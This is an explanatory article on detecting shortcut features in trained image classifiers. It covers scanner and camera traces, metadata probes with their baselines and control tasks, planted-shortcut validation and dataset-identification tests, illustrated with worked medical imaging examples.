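# Detecting Shortcut Features in Trained Vision Models with Confound and Metadata Probes

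## Shortcuts, confounds and the metadata of an image

An image classifier learns to assign labels, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", from pictures that people have already labeled. If most of the sick patients' pictures come from one scanner and most of the healthy patients' pictures from another, the classifier can get most labels right by recognizing the scanner. Its developers may not notice the problem until a hospital with different equipment starts to use it. Researchers look for this kind of fault with metadata probes, which are small classifiers that try to predict facts such as the camera model, the scanner or the file compression from the numbers a trained model computes internally. If a probe succeeds, researchers still need other tests to determine whether those facts affect the model's answers.

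A digital picture reaches the classifier as a grid of pixels, each usually holding three numbers for red, green and blue. Most modern classifiers process the grid in two stages. An encoder, which is a large neural network, turns the pixels into a list of numbers, typically several hundred or a few thousand of them. This list is the embedding of the image. A much smaller final layer then turns the embedding into an answer. In the chest X-ray networks that Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, examined, the final layer gives each number in the embedding a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and outputs a probability of disease. In symbols, the encoder f computes an embedding z = f(x) from the image x, and the final layer computes a score

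s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d·z_d + b,

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. Any classifier that works this way is a linear classifier. With more than two labels it keeps one set of weights for each and picks the label with the highest score. A k-nearest-neighbor classifier has no weights at all. It compares the embedding of a new image with the embeddings of labeled images, finds the k most similar ones (ten, say) and returns the commonest label among them.

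Encoders are expensive to train, so developers often train one on a very large collection of pictures and reuse it with frozen weights for many tasks. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) point out in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that freezing an encoder also preserves any irregularities it picked up in training. A sensitivity to camera models, for example, would pass to every classifier that uses the encoder.

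### Shortcuts and confounds

The general notion of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines it as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under different conditions. One of its examples is a network that recognizes cows by the grass around them and misclassifies a cow on a beach. The word now also refers to a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. A model that relies on such a cue fails when the correlation changes. Some researchers use the term "Clever Hans effect" instead, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' body language.

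The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines shortcuts more formally. Any correlation between the label and an image feature irrelevant to the task is spurious, however strong, and a shortcut occurs when the model bases its decisions on such a feature. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, since waterbirds do spend more time near water. Others come from the way people collected the data, as when every waterbird photograph in a dataset carries a photographer's signature and no landbird photograph does. A correlation between a scanner and a disease usually comes from data collection too.

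A confound is a variable, such as the hospital, that is associated with both an image's appearance and its label. Hospitals use different scanners and protocols, which give their images a distinctive style, and they also see different patients. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng et al., 2024) notes that a hospital specializing in cancer may supply more diseased cases than a community hospital. In causal inference, a confounder strictly has to *cause* both of the things it links, and the 2024 survey favors reserving the term for that meaning. A cancer hospital doesn't meet this definition because it doesn't cause its patients' cancer. Medical imaging papers tend to use the looser sense, which is more practical for hospitals. In that sense, the hospital is the confound, and the texture its scanner leaves in the pixels is the shortcut if a model relies on it.

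### Two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 chest X-rays, and the first treats far more sick patients than the second.

| | Sick | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Second hospital | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A rule that doesn't use the lungs at all could label every image from the first hospital "sick" and every image from the second "healthy". It would get 800 images right at each hospital, so its accuracy would be 1,600 out of 2,000, or 80%.

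Accuracy depends on the cutoff between "sick" and "healthy" scores, so medical studies usually also report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The hospital rule gives only two scores, high and low. With probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the sick patient comes from the first hospital and the healthy one from the second, and the rule ranks them correctly. With probability 0.32, both come from the same hospital and tie, which adds 0.16. The AUC is therefore 0.80, which could be mistaken for modest medical skill.

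When the two hospitals have the same share of sick patients, the rule is no better than chance. With equal numbers of images from each, it is right 50% of the time whatever that share is, and its AUC is 0.5. The correlation can also reverse, as Müller and Berens (2026) illustrate in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. If the second hospital became the one with 80% sick patients, the rule would be right 20% of the time.

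The same table serves to introduce Cramér's V, a measure of how strongly two categorical variables go together, from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. If hospital and illness were unrelated, each of the four inner cells would hold 500 images. Every cell is off by 300. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected count, which gives 4 × 300² / 500 = 720. Cramér's V is then

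V = √( χ² / (n × (m − 1)) ) = √(720 / 2,000) = 0.6,

where n is the number of images and m is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. One way to picture the value is that the same table would result if the diagnosis fixed the hospital for 60% of the images and a coin toss fixed it for the other 40%.

Ordinary photo collections show weaker links. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured the association between JPEG compression settings and object category in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. It was 0.047 in the smaller version, ImageNet-1k, and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. The association between camera settings and caption topic was 0.255 in a sample of the web collection Re-LAION-2B. The paper describes the ImageNet values as low and hard to interpret on their own, and values from a table with thousands of topics are hard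 to compare with those from a two-by-two table. The hospital example is still severe by comparison.

### Why a held-out test set misses the fault

Developers normally judge a model on images they kept out of training. They shuffle the collection and set aside, say, 400 of the 2,000 X-rays. About 160 of those will show sick patients from the first hospital and about 160 will show healthy patients from the second, so the hospital rule scores roughly 80% again. A held-out set catches overfitting, where a model has memorized quirks of individual training images that don't appear in new ones, but it misses the hospital rule because hospital and illness are linked in the held-out images too.

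The test can even rank the wrong model higher. A rival model that examines the lungs and is right 75% of the time at either hospital would score lower than the model that uses only the hospital on the held-out images, 75% to 80%, but higher where prevalence is equal, 75% to 50%. Combining the two cues would not improve accuracy on the original data. When they disagree, the hospital cue is more likely to be right, so the most accurate combined rule gives the same answers as the hospital cue alone. This fits one of the explanations in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, that models tend to learn shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones.

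In a toy example of the problem, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could solve the task using shape, location, or the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. All three rules give the same answers on new pictures drawn in the same way. When the researchers broke the link between shape and location, the network's accuracy fell to chance.

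Real scans show a smaller effect in the same direction. *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data* (Glocker, Robinson and colleagues, 2019) trained classifiers to predict sex from brain scans of 592 people in two British studies, matched for age and sex. With the sexes balanced at both sites, accuracy on held-out scans was 82.6%. With an 80/20 mix at one site and a 20/80 mix at the other, it rose to 85.9%. The rise was larger, from 79.7% to 84.8%, when the scans were aligned in a way that removed differences in brain size, which are part of the genuine signal. Accuracy rose because site had become a second cue to sex, not because the classifiers made better use of anatomy. Site was also easy to detect, and other classifiers in the study could tell the two sites apart in 97% to 99% of cases.

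Stojnić and colleagues gave each category of training photograph its own JPEG setting. As they strengthened the link between category and setting, accuracy fell on ordinary test photographs and rose on test photographs with the same category-specific settings. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), commonly used test sets often share the spurious correlations of the training data, as the second group of test photographs did, and average accuracy then overstates how well a model generalizes.

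If someone recorded which hospital each held-out image came from, the same images can also be used to compute the AUC within each hospital. In the first hospital, the rule gives every patient the same score, so its AUC is 0.5, even though its accuracy is still 80%. Someone would have to suspect the hospital already to run this check.

### How cameras, files and scanners mark the pixels

Image files often record facts such as the source hospital or camera in a header, as Exif tags. The classifier receives only the pixels, so it can detect these facts only through the traces they leave there. Ramos and colleagues distinguish acquisition parameters, which the camera and its settings determine at capture, from processing parameters, which describe what software does to the file afterward.

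The first traces of capture come from the lens. Verdoliva (2020) explains in *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* that no lens focuses all wavelengths perfectly, so the color channels end up slightly misaligned. A filter then lets each sensor element record only red, green or blue. The camera fills in the missing colors from neighboring elements, which leaves a faint periodic pattern that varies with the camera model. Manufacturing imperfections also make some sensor elements respond to light slightly more strongly than others. The resulting noise pattern, called photo-response non-uniformity, is stable enough to identify an individual camera, but it is weak and picture content easily masks it. The marks shared by all cameras of one model are much stronger.

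Camera settings leave cruder signs. A long exposure blurs movement, a wide aperture blurs the background, a high ISO speed amplifies noise along with the light, and a long focal length narrows the view. These settings also correlate with the subject of the photo. In Re-LAION-2B, Stojnić and colleagues found longer focal lengths for images with captions about football than for images with captions about plots of land.

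Processing then leaves marks on top of these:

- JPEG compression cuts the picture into small square blocks and discards fine detail in each one separately. Neighboring blocks no longer match at their edges, and a faint grid appears. Many JPEG files also store color more coarsely than brightness, a step known as chroma subsampling.
- Resizing forces the software to calculate new pixel values from old ones. That interpolation leaves detectable traces, as *A Survey of Machine Learning Techniques in Adversarial Image Forensics* (2020) describes, and different interpolation formulas leave different ones.
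- Sharpening exaggerates the contrast along edges.

Later processing can damage the traces that earlier processing left in an image. Verdoliva reports that forensic methods based on JPEG artifacts lose most of their power after slight recompression or a reduction to 90% of the original size.

Medical images also vary with how they are prepared and processed. For cancer diagnosis, laboratories freeze tissue or fix it in formalin before making slides, and the color of the stain varies with its formulation and how long it acts. The slide scanner's calibration and the file compression add further differences, and Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, call the combined result a site-specific signature. In computed tomography (CT), a computer reconstructs the picture from X-ray measurements. The texture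 of the noise depends mainly on the reconstruction method and its kernel, a filter that the operator selects, according to *Perceptual thresholds for differences in CT noise texture*. A smooth kernel suppresses noise but loses fine detail, while a sharp one keeps both, which is why the hospital in *Assessing the influence of kernel selection on chest computed tomography image quality* routinely produces a version of a chest scan with each. Scans of the same lung would therefore differ in texture between hospitals that use different reconstruction methods or kernels.

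### When metadata is legitimate evidence

Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the task. If the task is to sort birds by habitat, the water in the background is relevant and the plumage is the spurious cue. Sensor noise and compression grids are relevant when an investigator wants to know which camera took a photograph or whether someone has altered it. They can also help separate generated images from real ones. Stojnić and colleagues argue that sensitivity to metadata partly explains why some encoders do this well.

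The hospital is a harder case because it does carry information about disease. A doctor at a cancer center rightly expects more cancer. The hospital rule will stay right 80% of the time if the classifier stays at the same two hospitals and their patients do not change, but a new scanner or a software update can be enough to shift the correlation. Even while the correlation holds, the rule is useless to a doctor at either hospital, because it gives the same answer for every patient there. Developers who want the model to use local prevalence can enter the hospital as a separate input, which users can see and correct.

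Some of the features that identify a site may be biological. Howard and colleagues point out that centers treat different patients, whose tumors can differ under the microscope, so a method that removes everything site-specific may also remove biological signal.

### Present, encoded, used

A trace can be present in the image, encoded in the embedding, or used in the answer, and each claim needs its own evidence.

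An image's pixels can carry traces of its metadata, independent of any model. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) shrank brain scans to 12 × 12 × 12 values and trained a simple classifier directly on them. The classifier predicted the site with a score of 0.95, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Decoding the site from a brain model's embedding therefore does not show that the model learned anything about sites. "Site" in that study covers the scanner, its settings and the people each center recruited, so the trace may not come from the scanner alone.

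A trace is encoded if a classifier can recover it from the embedding better than chance. An encoder may discard a trace that is present in the image, so encoding requires a separate test, the metadata probe.

A trace is used if changing it changes the model's output. Take an embedding of just two numbers, where z₁ measures how cloudy the lungs look and z₂ is 1 for the first hospital's scanner and 0 for the second's. The scanner has no effect on the output if the final layer's weights are 1 and 0, but a large effect if they are 1 and 3. The embedding is the same in both cases, so any probe of it gives the same result. Real embeddings rarely separate features this cleanly, but the point also holds when features are mixed. Two tasks can use the same numbers with different weights and still be unrelated, as Glocker and colleagues show in the X-ray paper with a toy problem of colors and shapes.

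*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) gives a probable real example, a network trained to tell four standard views of a fetus apart in ultrasound images. A probe could identify the scanner from the network's frozen embeddings with 76.8% accuracy, but the weights for the views pointed in directions almost unrelated to those of the weights for the scanners. This suggests that the network carried the scanner information without using it, though the evidence comes from the weights alone. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends a more direct test for trained networks in general, which is to remove or change the information and see whether the later computation changes as expected.

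## How a metadata probe is built and checked

A metadata probe takes little computation because the encoder stays frozen and only a small classifier needs training. Most of the work is in choosing the images and a baseline for the score, because a probe can score well for reasons unrelated to the camera or scanner.

### From metadata labels to a score

Building a metadata probe starts with choosing the labels. Ramos and colleagues, for example, probed encoders for twelve properties. Four concerned image processing, such as JPEG compression, which had six classes (three quality settings combined with two kinds of chroma subsampling). The other eight concerned image acquisition, and their labels ranged from two classes (smartphones and other cameras) to 88 (individual camera models).

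Some labels are only stand-ins for the fact of interest. The radiology collection OpenI has no verified hospital labels, so *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) took its labels from the folders that hold the images. A probe that predicts the folder shows that the embedding contains some information about where the image came from, but doesn't show that this information identifies the hospital.

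The next step is to balance the classes. Some cameras are far more common than others, so a probe could score well by always predicting the most common one. For most acquisition properties, Ramos and colleagues kept only values with at least 5,000 images, set some images aside for testing, and cut the remaining classes down to the size of the smallest. They had also capped each photographer at ten pictures a month so that a few prolific people would not dominate the collection.

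The split between training and test images needs as much care. If a photographer owns one camera and has pictures on both sides of the split, a probe can identify the camera from that person's favorite subjects instead of any trace the camera leaves in the image. Ramos and colleagues therefore put all of a photographer's pictures on the same side. In pathology, where software cuts each slide into many small tiles, *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes tiles that share a slide, slides that share a patient and patients who share an institution. Which of these groups to keep on one side of the split depends on the label. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) describes probes for properties such as tumor subtype, with no patient or source site on both sides. A probe for the site itself can only be split by patient, since it needs training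 examples from every site it has to identify.

The researchers then run each image through the frozen encoder, with the resizing and cropping it normally requires, and store the embeddings. They freeze the encoder because further training could add metadata to the embeddings. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) explain in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* that, with the encoder frozen, all the learning happens in the probe.

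The usual probe is a linear classifier, which computes a score s_k = w_k·z + b_k from the embedding z for each of the K classes. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k | z) = exp(s_k) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)).

Training adjusts the weights to minimize the cross-entropy loss, which is the average penalty for giving the correct class a low probability:

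L = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | zᵢ),

where n is the number of training images and yᵢ is the correct class of image i. Suppose the scores for three cameras are 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The image adds 0.41 to the sum if the first camera took it and 2.41 if the third one did.

Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, called weight decay, to discourage the probe from fitting quirks of the training images. Ramos and colleagues chose the weight decay strength and learning rate by comparing 30 combinations on a validation set taken from the training images. They then retrained the probe on all the training images and only afterward computed its accuracy on the test set.

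### Continuous metadata and the choice of layer

Ramos and colleagues divided two numerical properties into classes, 16 for exposure time and 13 for focal length. This allows the same probe and accuracy score for every property, but a near miss then counts as much as a large error.

The alternative is to predict the number directly with a linear regression. *Contrastive Image-Metadata Pre-Training for Materials Transmission Electron Microscopy* (2026) recovered seven microscope parameters from the same frozen embedding, using a separate regression for each. This is not very surprising, because the encoder was trained to match images with their metadata.

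Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, used a regression to predict patients' ages from the embeddings of chest X-ray models. Age describes the patient, but the same method applies to scanner metadata. They scored the probe by its mean absolute error, the average difference in years between predicted and true age. A lower error means the embedding contains more information about age.

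An encoder computes its embedding in successive layers, and researchers can probe any of them. Brown and colleagues chose the penultimate layer, whose output goes directly into the final classifier. This is a sensible default for studying shortcuts, because an earlier layer may carry a trace of the metadata that later layers discard before it can affect the answer. Trying every layer and reporting the best result also raises the risk of a false positive. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) criticizes an earlier study of language models for not correcting for this.

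### What each comparison rules out

The simplest baseline for a probe's accuracy is chance, which is one divided by the number of classes when the classes are equally large, or 11.1% for nine camera makers. If the classes are unequal, the baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) gives an example from language models, in which a linear probe scored 81.2% on a task with two possible answers. Random guessing would have scored 50%, but always giving the more common answer would have scored 78.3%.

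A probe can score above chance by luck on a small test set. To estimate how often, researchers shuffle the metadata labels, train a new probe, record its score and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one. Researchers should shuffle labels between whole patients, because images of the same patient are not independent observations. They also have to retrain the probe each time to limit false positives. In Braun's simulations with nothing to detect, a method that kept the fitted probe fixed gave a false positive in up to 9% of cases, compared with 2% for a permutation test that refitted it.

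For continuous metadata, the probe is compared with a constant guess instead of chance accuracy. Brown and colleagues guessed the mean age of the training patients for everyone and were off by 13.6 years on average. The median would have been a slightly stricter baseline, because it is the constant that minimizes absolute error on the training patients. Their probes were off by 11.3 to 11.9 years, and a permutation test ruled out luck as the reason for the improvement. It is less clear whether an improvement of this size reflects a lot of information about age or a little.

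To find out, they trained a dedicated model to predict age from the pixels, with none of its weights frozen, and its error was 6.4 years. The probes had closed between 24% and 32% of the gap between the constant guess and the dedicated model. For a skin-disease model in the same study, the error was 13.29 years for the constant guess, 9.58 for the probe and 7.32 for the dedicated model, so the probe closed 62% of the gap. The dedicated model gives only an estimate of how much signal the images contain, since a better design or more training data might lower its error further. It is particularly useful when a probe fails, because if the dedicated model fails too, the images may not contain the signal at all.

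Another comparison replaces the trained encoder with one of the same design but with random weights. This is a more demanding baseline than chance, because a random network transforms its input without necessarily destroying information. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) demonstrated this with simulated data generated from two hidden coordinates. Once an untrained network had about 100 outputs, a linear probe could recover both coordinates almost perfectly, as well as it could from a trained network. In real language models the baseline is usually lower, but it can still be well above chance. Li and colleagues' linear probe identified parts of speech with 89.6% accuracy from a trained model and 38.8% from a randomly reset one, while always guessing the most common part of speech would have scored 12.6%.

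If a probe predicts the scanner just as well from an untrained encoder's embeddings, researchers cannot say that training taught the encoder to represent scanners. This result does not rule out a shortcut, because a classifier built on the embeddings could still use the scanner information, whatever its origin.

Kutluozen and colleagues also reversed the direction of prediction and measured how much of the embedding's variation the hidden coordinates could explain. In wide untrained networks, the coordinates explained only about 20% of the variation, even though the probe recovered them nearly perfectly. A probe can thus easily recover information that accounts for little of the embedding's variation.

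### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with enough weights can memorize its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this for language models. Their real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. The control task gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorizing its label. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

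Hewitt and Liang compared a linear probe with a small neural network that had one hidden layer:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two were equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have memorized most of its answers.

Images have no vocabulary, so the equivalent test draws one random label for each patient, photographer or slide and gives it to all the images in that group. What this measures depends on how the images are split into training and test sets. If no patient appears in both sets, memorizing labels doesn't help and the probe should score at chance. A higher score suggests leakage, such as duplicate images or two records for the same person. If patients appear in both sets, the score measures how well the probe can recognize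 individuals.

Bussola, Maggio and colleagues (2019) ran this test on tiles from breast tumor slides in *AI slipping on tiles*, a study of ordinary diagnostic classifiers, not metadata probes. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is about 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. With random patient labels, the coefficient was 0.354 when they split the tiles at random and −0.065 when they split by patient. The leak also had a large effect on the real task, where a neural network classifier distinguishing eight tumor types scored 0.92 on the test data with the random split and 0.54 with the patient split.

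In extreme cases a model learns almost nothing but the shortcut. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, examined voice recordings from 22 people with and without Parkinson's disease. After they shuffled the diagnoses between people, classifiers still typically reached an AUC of 0.95, because recordings of the same person were in both the training and test sets. Classifiers trained on the true diagnoses did no better. The scores fell when the researchers included more people, because individuals became harder to recognize.

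Differences in selectivity between two encoders are hard to interpret, because the control score depends on the embeddings as well as the probe. When Li and colleagues ran one control task on a trained language model and a randomly reset one, the same linear probe scored 48.8% on the trained model and 35.8% on the reset one. Within one encoder, though, selectivity can reveal differences that don't show up in accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that the first layer of their language model gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4), possibly because the probe on the first layer relied more on recognizing individual words.

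### A worked example

Suppose researchers want to know whether an encoder carries traces of four scanners. They have five images from each of 100 patients per scanner, or 2,000 images in total, and hold out 20 patients per scanner for testing. They get these results:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25% |
| Probe with shuffled labels, best of 1,000 runs | 38% |
| Probe on an untrained encoder | 40% |
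| Probe on the trained encoder | 65% |
| Dedicated model trained on the pixels | 85% |

None of the shuffled runs reached 65%, so the p-value is below 0.001. The probe closes two thirds of the gap between chance and the dedicated model (40 points out of 60), compared with a quarter for the untrained encoder (15 out of 60).

The scores of the shuffled runs vary widely because the 400 test images come from only 80 patients. If the images were independent, the standard error around a chance score of 25% would be √(0.25 × 0.75 / 400), or 2.2 percentage points. If the probe always gives a patient's five images the same answer, there are effectively only 80 observations and the standard error is 4.8 points.

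Now suppose the researchers had split the images at random, so that almost every test patient also had images in the training set. The accuracy rises to 86%. They suspect a leak, assign each patient a random scanner label and find that the probe scores 70% on those labels. If it recognizes the patient in a share q of the test images and is right a quarter of the time on the rest, then

q + 0.25 × (1 − q) = 0.70,

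which gives q = 0.6. With the real labels, the probe would get those 60% right through the patient and, assuming the remaining images are no harder than average, 65% of the other 40% right through the scanner trace. The total is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.86, so recognizing patients explains the whole rise. Selectivity falls from 40 points with the patient split (65 − 25) to 16 with the random one (86 − 70).

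### When the subject gives away the camera

The biggest risk with a metadata probe is that it may infer the camera from the subject of the photograph. Besides the link between football and long focal lengths, Stojnić and colleagues found in Re-LAION-2B that aperture settings differed between pictures captioned as weddings and as eyewear, and that exposure times differed between those captioned as birds and as kitchens. If half the pictures in a collection come from smartphones, and 70% of those show food but only 30% of the others do, a probe that detects only food will identify the type of camera correctly 70% of the time.

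None of the checks described so far shows whether the probe is detecting the camera's trace or the subject of the photo. Testing on new photographers doesn't help, because they have the same habits as the ones in the training set. Shuffling the labels breaks the camera's link to the subject as well as its link to the trace. Comparison with an untrained encoder can mislead, because an untrained encoder represents subjects poorly, which makes the trained one look more sensitive to cameras than it is. The problem must be solved by choosing the right images.

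Researchers can break the link between processing metadata and image class by assigning the processing at random. Ramos and colleagues drew a random setting for every training image and processed the test images with each setting in turn. A picture of a dog was then as likely to have heavy compression as a picture of a car. Most of these files had already been processed before the experiment, so the probe detects the latest step in a history that is otherwise unknown.

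Researchers can select photographs so that every subject appears equally often with every camera, even though they can't change which camera took each one. Stojnić and colleagues did something similar when they built a training set for encoders. For each combination of camera maker and settings, they reduced every caption topic to the size of the rarest one. This lowered the association between topic and metadata (Cramér's V) from 0.255 to 0.166. A balanced grid discards a lot of data, because the rarest combination limits the size of all the others. It also balances only the defined topics, so differences within a topic can remain. Within "football", for example, professionals with long lenses still take different pictures from parents with phones.

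A related safeguard is to train the probe on some kinds of content and test it on others. Kutluozen and colleagues trained a probe for object positions on synthetic scenes in one drawing style, then tested it on scenes with similar layouts in another style. Similarly, if a camera probe trained on kitchens still works on street scenes, it is unlikely to depend on what kitchens look like.

Masking removes the subject from the picture. Ramos and colleagues covered the central 95% of each photograph, leaving a thin border. They chose that percentage by covering more of the ImageNet photographs until the encoders could no longer identify the subject. Masking works on any existing collection, but it hides most of the camera's traces along with the subject, and a strip of sky or grass in the border can still hint at the subject. A masked probe's score is therefore better evidence that a trace exists,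 as it did in that study, than of how strong the trace is. Accuracy rose when they removed the mask, which suggests that the subject helps predict camera settings, though the larger visible area may also have helped.

The most direct remedy is to photograph the same thing with different devices. For their PairCams collection, Ramos and colleagues took 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair shows the same object or scene from the same angle, taken once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Pathologists can do the same by scanning one slide with several scanners. The SCORPION collection, which *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) uses, contains ten regions from each of 48 slides, with each region captured on five scanners, for a total of 2,400 images.

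Both images of a pair should go on the same side of the split. Otherwise, a probe that has memorized the scene from training will tend to give the second image the label of the first, which is always wrong, and its accuracy may fall below chance. Pairing controls for the subject better than the other methods, but paired collections are small and cover few devices. The devices can also differ in age as well as type. In PairCams, all the digital cameras date from 2014 or earlier and the smartphones from 2018 or later, except for one 2013 phone that took only 10 of the pictures, so the collection can hardly separate the type of camera from its age.

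### Linear probes, flexible probes and null results

Researchers usually prefer linear probes because they have less capacity to memorize, as Hewitt and Liang's comparison showed. Linear probes also suit the search for shortcuts because many classifiers have a linear final layer, and a linear probe detects the information that such a layer could use directly.

A linear probe can miss information that depends on how numbers in the embedding combine. Suppose two numbers have the same sign for one camera and opposite signs for another, all four sign patterns are equally common, and the sizes of the numbers carry no information about the camera. No weighted sum of the two can separate the cameras reliably, but a small neural network can. Hewitt and Liang found that a more flexible probe also did better at predicting which words in a sentence depend on which others. A network with one hidden layer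 scored 92.3%, and a simpler probe scored 89.0%.

A flexible probe makes sense if the model under study feeds its embeddings into further nonlinear layers, which could also use nonlinear combinations of the embedding's features. But if the embedding preserves all the information in the image, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can extract anything the image contains. Its results then reveal more about the image than about the encoder. Hewitt and Liang recommend restricting such probes and checking their selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy, while dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably raise it.

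A null result from a linear probe is weak evidence that the trace is absent. Braun, summarizing earlier work on probing, notes that such a result shows only that a linear classifier could not recover the property at the chosen point in the model. The model may encode the trace in another layer or nonlinearly. The probe may also have failed because there were too few training images or the metadata contained mistakes. A null result is stronger evidence if a dedicated model finds the trace in the same images, a flexible probe also fails, and the test set is large enough to rule out all but a small effect.

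### Planted shortcuts

Researchers also need to check whether their whole procedure, not only the probe, can tell a model with a shortcut from one without. Because nobody knows for certain which shortcuts an ordinary model has, they plant one by training a model on data altered so that metadata correlates with the label, then see whether their method detects it. As a negative control, they also train a model on balanced data, where metadata and label are unrelated. If the method reports a shortcut there too, it is responding to something else.

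Stojnić and colleagues tied JPEG settings to ImageNet categories by changing the image files. They gave each training image its category's setting, one of 22, with probability p, and a random setting otherwise. A probe for the JPEG setting scored close to chance at p = 0, and its accuracy rose as p increased.

Brown and colleagues changed which X-rays they used without altering the images. In the original data, patients with fluid around the lungs were on average 3 years older than those without. They widened the gap to 11 years by dropping some older patients without fluid and some younger patients with it. For the balanced version, they approximately matched the age distributions of the two groups. Selecting real images avoids artificial-looking data, but it leaves fewer training examples and gives less exact control than recompressing files.

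Whether a method should return a negative result depends on what it is meant to detect. A patient's age shows in an X-ray whether or not it correlates with disease, so a probe may well recover age from a model trained on balanced data. That result would be correct, because the probe tests only whether the model encodes age. A test of whether the model uses age should find nothing in that case, as Brown and colleagues' test did.

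A method that has passed tests only on strong planted shortcuts could miss a weaker natural one. In Stojnić and colleagues' design, the planted correlation, measured by Cramér's V, is roughly equal to p, so even p = 0.1 gives a correlation about twice as strong as the 0.047 they measured between JPEG settings and categories in ImageNet-1k. Planting correlations of several strengths, down to the level found in real data, shows where detection begins to fail.

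## Classifiers that identify the source dataset of an image

A metadata probe needs a label for each image's camera, scanner or compression, and many collections don't have these labels. Researchers know which collection each image came from, so they can use that as the label instead. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) turned this into a test called "Name That Dataset". Most image datasets of the time aimed to sample the visual world as broadly as possible, so they should have been hard to tell apart. If a classifier could still tell which dataset an image came from, Torralba and Efros took that as a sign of bias.

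In "Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" (2011), Torralba and Efros trained a linear classifier on simple visual features of 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets. It named the right dataset for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing. Some of this accuracy was unsurprising, since some datasets favored street scenes and others single objects. But a classifier that saw only cropped pictures of cars, from five datasets, still scored 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. The easiest crops to recognize suggest that this was partly because one dataset showed its cars mostly from the side and another had many racing cars.

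"Bias" in this test covers any consistent difference between collections. Racing cars in one collection are a difference in content, while different file compression would be a processing trace, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish between them. Most later debate about the test is over which kind the classifiers detect.

### The test on modern web collections

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment on three much larger datasets: YFCC (images from Flickr), CC (captioned web images), and DataComp (images filtered from a web crawl). A neural network trained on a million images from each identified the source of 84.7% of held-out images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4%, although they could browse labeled examples for as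 long as they liked.

As a negative control, Liu and He drew three "datasets" at random from YFCC alone. Accuracy on held-out images stayed at about 33%, which is chance, so the method doesn't detect differences where there are none. To check whether the network relied on faint traces such as compression artifacts, they also trained and tested it on images degraded with noise, blur, color changes or low resolution. Accuracy fell to between 68.4% and 81.1%, still well above chance, and they concluded that the network used more than low-level traces.

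In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) looked for the differences between datasets. They converted every image into a form that keeps only part of its information, then trained a new classifier on the converted images.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Images compressed to a short code and reconstructed by a neural network | 77.4% |
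| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Maps marking each pixel as wall, sky and so on | 69.8% |
| One-sentence captions written by an AI model | 63.8% |
| Boxes with the names of the objects in them | 61.9% |
| New images generated from the captions | 58.1% |
| The average color of each image | 48.5% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

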